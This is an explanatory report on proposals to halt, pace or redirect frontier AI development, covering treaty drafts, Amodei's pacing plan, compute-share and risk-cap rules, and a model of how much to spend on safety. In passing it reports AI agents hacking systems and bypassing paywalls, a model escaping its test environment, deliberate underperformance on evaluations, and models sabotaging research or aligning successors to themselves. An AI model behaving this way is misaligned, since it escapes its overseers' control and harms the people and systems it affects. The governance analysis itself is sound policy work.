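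One commenter replied that the ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes serious risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Another worried that it might be far too high. If superintelligence needed only 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, could train it in just over a day, and no government could enforce a limit.

The chip rules are meant to stop people from secretly breaking the training limits. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to register the chips and move them to a monitored facility. The owner would still own the chips and could use them remotely. The threshold is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s can realistically perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup>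 FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A hobbyist could work freely, but a secret project on unregistered chips would be impractically slow unless it could combine many small clusters.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Concentrated production makes this easier, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inside a monitored facility, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

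Existing chatbots would stay legal, as would specialised AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars. The technical body could let such specialised systems exceed the training limit. The Swedish mammography software and the hurricane model would almost certainly qualify. GPT-6 designs proteins, but a more capable successor would not qualify, so the agreement would give up some scientific benefits of general models.

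The draft is out of date in one respect. It lets existing models keep running partly because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. By September 2026, according to Amodei, newer models were doing that. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and accept that governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. An agreement written today would probably need to be more intrusive than theirs.

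Members would first punish violations with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the data centres of a country that was trying to build superintelligence, even if that country had never joined. A member could withdraw with a year's notice but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

### The cost of restricting research

The proposal calls restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but includes them because better algorithms would make a limit on compute ineffective. On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and developers could train such a model without telling anyone. An ordinary home computer might eventually be enough to train it.

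Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need much less compute from the start.

The ban would therefore cover better ways to train general models, methods for spreading training across many sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Member countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside risky organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. Monitoring those staff may be manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and people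 outside the leading companies, including students, could also develop prohibited methods.

The authors hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but admit they might have to be fairly broad within it. They also list wider drawbacks. The world would lose useful capabilities, investors and companies would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers over chips and researchers.

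They answer the last worry by arguing that carrying on is worse for freedom, since a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a reasonable point, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of their case. They think nobody is likely to work out how to control superintelligence on the current path, and a small group can't rule through it unless somebody does. The argument should therefore appeal most to readers who are more optimistic about alignment than they are.

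### How a halt compares with other strategies

Six months before the draft, two of its authors compared four strategies in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Barnett and Scher (2025) rated how much risk each one involves:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the ability to stop AI, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
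| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Harmful lock-in" means the world getting stuck with something like a permanent global dictatorship.

Barnett and Scher think light regulation, the option closest to proceeding, cannot last, because governments will want more control once AI becomes important to their armies and economies. In the meantime, companies would race each other, and some would release powerful models that anyone could download, including people who wanted to make biological weapons. Better defences would not solve this, since such weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

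A US government project could restrict access to dangerous models and impose safeguards centrally. But it would have to stay ahead of China without provoking a war, keep control of the AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and then avoid a power grab by the people running it. Failure at any of these could be disastrous.

Mutual sabotage needs little cooperation, but it works only while countries can see and damage each other's projects. It would therefore depend, oddly, on security that stops terrorists but is weak enough for rival governments to get through.

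A halt would delay the benefits of AI and be hard to arrange. It is also an incomplete strategy, because the world would still have to decide what to do afterwards. Barnett and Scher favour it anyway because they consider it the most credible way to avoid extinction. They want governments to start by building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development on demand. People who oppose a halt now could still support building one.

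The ratings are the authors' judgements, and they are somewhat too favourable to a halt. The "low" risk of losing control assumes that the halt works. The difficulty of achieving a halt is listed as a drawback but does not change the rating. A halt that several countries secretly ignored might be nearly as dangerous as open competition, so a fair comparison would also need to account for how likely each strategy is to succeed.

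### Who backs a halt in 2026

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former British minister, wants the UK to lead negotiations on an international moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in February, Hunt argues that military powers have their own reason to agree, because they could lose control of weapons systems that depend on AI. He also notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

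Hunt's main precedents are the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 percent of countries have ratified. Both show that rivals can agree to give up weapons, but they are weaker precedents for a technology from which companies also expect to make enormous amounts of money.

Sanders gives the broadest grounds for halting, which go well beyond loss of control. His ban on superintelligence is permanent, unlike the Statement's, which includes a condition for lifting it.

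Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at a New York conference on 18 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, he used to prefer narrow technical rules but gave up on them after companies blocked them for years. Specialised models would be exempt, and labs could still sell access to their existing models. He wants labs to use the pause to make their models more reliable, remove hidden backdoors and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing the pause would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

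Six days earlier, four nonprofits had asked a San Francisco court for a halt that would not require new legislation. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want an immediate order barring each company from building or deploying anything more capable than its best current model, Nagle reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*. They also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

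The advocacy groups base their claim on California's Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the AI companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. The groups say this conduct has already harmed them by forcing them to divert resources from other planned work, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports.

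The evidence consists of past incidents and AI companies' own statements about future risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university library, entered an Australian health database, sent false information to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to see Georgia's vote counts. It also quotes Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

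The incidents are concrete but far less serious than extinction. A judge may hesitate to stop an industry because of the warnings about extinction, since they are forecasts. The plaintiffs therefore need to convince the court that the small failures are early signs of one that could cause extinction. People who regard AI as a controllable tool deny this.

Phil Aroneanu, the head of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans have a say in its future, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. His conditions are close to the Statement's two, but a California court can impose them only on the companies in the case, so even a complete victory would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

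## The case for restricting the pace of development

Supporters of pacing think a fairly short, well-timed delay could provide most of the safety of a long halt. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spend the time on alignment. The benefits of AI would arrive a year or two late, and some people would die waiting. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a cure that comes two years late still works for everyone who falls ill afterwards, so on this view most of the long-run benefit remains.

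The value of a slowdown depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks one made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. When Patel asks what a pause is for, Amodei answers that today's models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. His argument depends heavily on labs learning something during the delay. If they learned nothing, a one-year delay would only postpone the danger by a year. Gan's model of compute rules is one attempt to work out what the extra time would achieve.

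### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown because of two developments. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Either development would be less serious alone, because fast progress is much less frightening if models reliably do what their developers intend, and disobedient models are manageable while they are weak.

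The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
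3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first of Amodei's three steps to pace AI development. The second needs an antitrust waiver, because an agreement among competitors to slow down their products resembles a cartel. The third has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Because laws take time, Amodei also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

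Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting. Under pacing, companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares partly on the technical question of whether anyone can make superintelligence safe with methods like today's.

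Some supporters want something milder. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that developers should keep building more advanced models but test them more strictly before release, as drug companies do with new medicines. Like Huang's rule against shipping unsafe products, stricter testing before release would not have stopped the July attack. Amodei's plan also covers what happens inside the labs.

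Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in backing the essay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". These endorsements were weaker than the headlines suggested. Musk's was only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan, though Altman did promise to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's government was also hostile.

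### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI help.

A few weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress was not good enough by January. No particular incident prompted it. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and had set up restricted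 computing clusters for its most sensitive models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is only 6 to 12 percent of his goal of "an extra year or two". METR's estimate also suggests that the delay is small. A lab working at double speed gains 52 extra weeks of progress a year, measured at the old pace. Stopping completely for six weeks would remove only 12 of them, and Anthropic postponed just one stage of training. Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

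The second essay also outlines a law that would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, accept embedded evaluators, and submit to tests by a government agency or a licensed third party. Regulators could block training as well as release. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. They also could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on compute but, as Diario TI notes, proposes no values for them. Without values, nobody can tell how much the law would slow development.

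OpenAI said its training pause in September came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports. In a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said the company now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a run will be safe, before major reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards).

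On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI would set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. The proposal relies on agreement between companies, but Amodei now thinks self-regulation is not enough.

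Both companies kept releasing more advanced models in the meantime, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. These releases are consistent with pacing, which allows progress, but they make the slowdown hard to see from outside.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Two months before Amodei's essay, employees of the frontier companies made a more modest request. They wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. More than 1,300 people eventually signed. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that Amodei was one of them.

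The letter asks only for the ability to slow down, so a person who wanted full speed for another two years could sign it without contradiction. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three implicit claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and building the option to pace is a good response. They favour preparations that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown.

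Critics accused the signatories of asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The complaint is fairer against Amodei, who runs a company, than against an engineer, who would only lose a job by stopping. It also partly misses the letter's point, since a lab that stops on its own has no way to check what its rivals are doing.

### Four ways to set the pace

A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested what the tools might look like, setting out four tentative rules for American companies. The group would introduce them roughly in order, from the simplest to the most demanding, but would use either the second or the third, not both.

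| Rule | What is measured | Who checks | Modelled or expected effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop | Share of compute serving outside customers, which must be 100 percent | Auditors inside the company, or perhaps just whistleblowers if penalties are harsh | No frontier training while it lasts |
| Minimum share for customers | The same share, at least 70 percent | Auditors inside the company | Slower, with most of the extra time at lower capability levels |
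| Nine-month lag | When a model finished training, and whether it is helping with AI research | Auditors who can see what the model is doing | Faster than the 70 percent rule at lower capability levels, slower at higher ones |
| Risk cap | Estimated existential risk from each company over a coming period | Several outside assessors with employee-level access | Slowest when the danger is greatest |

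The temporary stop is a stopgap during which a company would have to use its chips to serve customers or leave them idle, so it could not train models. It could still prepare by generating training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

The 70 percent rule lets some development continue. Combined with the group's minimum share for safety research, it leaves 5 percent of compute for capability work. The group assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability work would. It ran these shares through its forecasting model, starting from Automated Coder, its name for the point at which AI has fully automated software engineering.

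Slowing all development by the same factor adds most of the extra time too early. Suppose (with invented figures) that the first half of the transition to superintelligence takes 12 months at full speed and the second half takes 2. A rule that makes everything three times slower adds 24 months to the first half but only 4 to the second, when the systems are most dangerous and most useful for safety research.

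Companies could get around the 70 percent rule by doing capability work through their customers. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back, or the company could train on its customers' conversations. The group would forbid both. The government would also test each company's models and adjust the shares if the models improved too fast. This would give companies a reason to make models underperform on purpose. Auditors could look for this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see how well it can perform.

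The nine-month lag would slow recursive self-improvement directly, because only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The faster AI is improving, the further a nine-month-old model is behind the newest one, and the more the rule slows progress. People who doubt that fast self-improvement will happen therefore have less reason to object, since they should expect the rule to have little effect. The lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or align its successor to itself. By comparison, Amodei's proposed wait is two to three months, and Anthropic's is two weeks.

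The hard part is deciding when training ends. Developers often keep training a model after the main run, and a company might argue that the latest changes were too small to restart the clock. A commenter on AI Futures Project's post raised this problem and also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment.

A risk cap would allow fast progress when it was safe and require caution otherwise. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, a cap would give the company a reason to withdraw the model until it had a fix, and to use a safer design even if that needed ten times as much compute. Merely slowing down would be a poor response. The main way to cheat would be to persuade the assessors that a dangerous model was safe. Companies would certainly try, and the group doubts it would be easy to build an institution that could resist the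 pressure.

All four rules need legal force. The group thinks the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. One reader objected that no existing statute mentions compute shares or training runs, and estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. The median forecasts within the AI Futures Project put Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030, so the rule might well arrive too late. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that the government had already restricted AI models in 2026. The 2026 restrictions covered access to finished models, however, which makes them a weak precedent for controlling how a company uses its own chips.

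Another problem is that auditors depend on the company's permission. Anthropic gives METR employee-level access, but could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to delay a model. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this objection, but his voluntary scheme does not.

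### Where 1 percent a month comes from

The AI Futures Project illustrates the risk cap with numbers it describes as highly uncertain. In its example, the transition at full speed from Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The cap reduces that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the average risk is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

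Assuming the transition still takes 18 months, three companies will work for a total of 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent chance *p* of a takeover, the chance of no takeover is (1 − *p*)<sup>54</sup>. For a total risk of 40 percent, this must equal 0.6, so *p* is about 0.94 percent. Rounding *p* up to 1 percent gives a total risk of 42 percent. At full speed the monthly figure is about 2.5 percent, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by roughly 60 percent.

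But the transition takes 18 months at full speed, and slowing down should lengthen it. The group thinks pacing in the US alone could add about a year. Over 30 months, a risk of 1 percent per company per month would produce a total risk of about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the monthly risk per company would have to average about 0.57 percent.

The number of companies matters just as much. Six companies at 1 percent a month each would produce a total risk of about 66 percent in 18 months. To keep the total fixed, a government would have to tighten the cap whenever a new company reached the frontier, or keep new companies out. The group also expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the maximum above the average.

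The AI Futures Project itself calls a 1 percent monthly risk enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The group warns that companies might struggle to meet even the 1 percent standard because capabilities would be changing so quickly.

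### Is a 40 percent risk acceptable?

People who want a halt find these numbers appalling. Scher and colleagues thought a 10 percent chance of extinction was enough to justify a worldwide halt, while the AI Futures Project's example accepts a 40 percent chance of a takeover. Amodei's milder proposals face similar criticism. AI safety experts argue that his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has a bill with Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports parts of Amodei's legislative outline but considers the safety standard Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate".

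Supporters of restriction can reply that a 40 percent risk is better than a 75 percent risk, and that the United States may not be able to reduce it much further on its own. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, roughly twice as long as Scher and colleagues estimate. An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time. The 40 percent is therefore the risk that remains when one country acts alone, which is a strong argument for seeking an agreement. The catch-up estimates also suggest that Amodei's "year or two" is at or beyond the limit of what his second step could achieve without the third.

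People who want to proceed object to the 75 percent instead. In principle, a risk cap should not bother them much, as long as the assessors can tell how large the danger is. If it is negligible, they will find that every company is far below the cap, and development can continue at full speed.

### Can assessors measure the risk?

Nobody has measured a monthly risk of AI takeover, and METR's existing report on frontier risks contains no numerical estimates. Aviation engineers can test parts until they fail and study past crashes, but an AI assessor has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, posed by systems that may change before the month is over. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies again, and is more serious here because the number would have legal force.

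The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' risk estimates. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.01, 0.5 and 5 percent. The average is 1.8 percent, which is above the cap, so the company must stop or make changes. If the third assessor were replaced by another who also said 0.5 percent, the average would fall to 0.34 percent, well within the cap, even though the company had not changed. Disagreements this large are likely because experts disagree about what kind of thing AI is. The choice of assessors could therefore affect the result more than anything the company did.

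That choice would give the government a lot of power. An official who wanted to punish a company could appoint pessimists, and nobody could prove that their judgement was biased. A compute share or a training date is much harder to manipulate, but these simpler measures are only loosely related to danger. The group accepts this trade-off and recommends starting with the simpler rules while assessors gain experience.

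Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement would be hard to verify from outside. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles under the Cold War arms treaties he takes as a model, whereas a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only at companies that admit them.

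### Do the companies serve themselves?

Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but does not think the AI industry can restrain itself. He notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day it announced its six-week delay. One day's trading doesn't show why investors were buying, but it gives little sign that they expected the delay to hurt the company.

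The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* repeats the common complaint that regulation favours established companies, and questions the independence of the evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. These ties do not prove that an evaluator would hide anything, but a company should not choose and pay the people who decide whether it may continue development.

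Parts of Amodei's proposal count against the theory that he only wants protection. It would exempt small companies and let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. It also would not shield companies that obey the law from lawsuits, which is the protection Huang suspected the companies of seeking. But the exemption would do less for a start-up about to reach the frontier, and a risk cap that had to tighten with every new company would make that start-up even less welcome.

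The industry's request for an antitrust waiver arouses the most suspicion, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law does discourage labs from cooperating on safety, and quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably do the same. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption to start.

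*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, proposes that developers pause when their models fail safety tests. It describes four versions, from purely voluntary pauses to a legal requirement to test models and stop when they show dangerous capabilities. Competitors who agree among themselves to stop may break antitrust law. A legal requirement may avoid this problem because the companies would not need to agree with each other. It would also mean that neither Amodei nor any other chief executive sets the pace.

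## The case for moving money and computing power to safety research

Halting and pacing both slow capability research. Redirecting resources can speed up safety research while capability research continues, so it needs much less agreement. Nobody has to define a dangerous model, prove that a catastrophe is likely or wait for China to agree. If the danger turns out to be small, the loss is some unnecessary research. Supporters of every other option can back redirecting resources, although many of them think it is far from enough.

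Two leading labs moved some resources towards safety in the summer of 2026. OpenAI did so in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies also paused some training, so neither case shows the effect of moving resources alone.

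### Protective technologies first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means building protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, because people can rarely prevent an invention forever but can influence the order in which inventions arrive. For AI, the principle favours developing reliable methods to align and monitor systems before anyone builds one that could resist those methods.

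*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications at the time concerned safety.

The principle of differential technological development is awkward to apply to AI because the protective tool and the dangerous one are often the same model. An AI that finds holes in software can help the owner fix them or an attacker exploit them. In a passage from *An Alien Mind* that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki (2026) calls the need to build defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. That warning is necessary because the principle no longer rules anything out if a new frontier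 model counts as a protective technology.

### Current spending on safety

Philanthropic spending is the easiest part to count. The table in the *AI safety funder bulletin* adds up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. These figures are best guesses. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and the $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy comes from roughly doubling its total for the first six months.

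*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts total spending in 2017 at only about $9 million. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, gives a little over $100 million for 2024. That figure covers work on existential risk, while the bulletin covers AI safety more generally, so funding probably did not grow fivefold in a single year, though it has clearly grown fast.

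AI companies keep most of their safety spending secret. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but declined to supply better ones. Counting publications is no more reliable. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used an AI model to sort research outputs by title, and warns that a company's blog and a paper index are not comparable.

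The big sums are in compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Five percent of that would be $2.5 billion, more than all the philanthropic funding in the bulletin.

### How much would be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts his estimate from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they write safety rules. This value is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

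At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. American GDP per head is about $85,000, so removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would be worth more than the country produces in a year.

Covid-19 is a rough comparison. It carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier paper he co-wrote assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid Covid deaths altogether.

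Neither calculation covers how much safety the money would buy, so Jones adds a model. A typical person gives up some income every year for a fixed period, after which a one-time catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If total spending over the period equals *S* years of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)<sup>*S*</sup>]

where δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk which money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that one full year of GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the period is ten years. Half a percentage point of risk is therefore out of reach, and every year's worth of GDP halves whatever is left of the other half. Spending one year of GDP cuts the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Future generations count for nothing.

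The best amount is the one at which another dollar costs as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. Jones gets 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Changing one input at a time gives a wide range:

| Assumption | Optimal spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 1 percent risk | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
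| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year of GDP eliminates four-fifths of the removable part | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The catastrophe is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Very effective spending lowers the answer slightly, because less money does the job.

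Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent and similarly wide ranges for the other inputs. The average answer was 8.1 percent of GDP, but a third of the runs gave zero, mostly because they combined a small risk with ineffective spending. Starting from the baseline, either lowering the assumed risk to 0.1 percent or making the spending five times less effective brings the answer to zero. When Jones allowed risks up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and only 13 percent of runs gave zero. Gilson (2026) quotes his conclusion that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

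### Ten years of costs

These percentages look far too high on the paper's own figures. With the 1 percent risk, a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the catastrophe strikes, so Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that equals about 120 years of average consumption. Removing the whole risk would therefore be worth 1.2 years of income, and removing the half that spending can affect would be worth 0.6. But the model's optimal spending is 15.8 percent of income a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of income, to remove two-thirds of that half. That reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of income, so it costs almost four times what it is worth.

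The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula counts ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost. Counting all ten years of cost makes each dollar a tenth as effective, which has the same effect on the best amount to spend as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's results for risks of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent then apply to risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent. At a 1 percent risk, the best amount is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent, and most of the simulation runs would probably give zero too.

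This correction is large, but under these assumptions, anyone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent should still want to spend about 8 percent of GDP a year.

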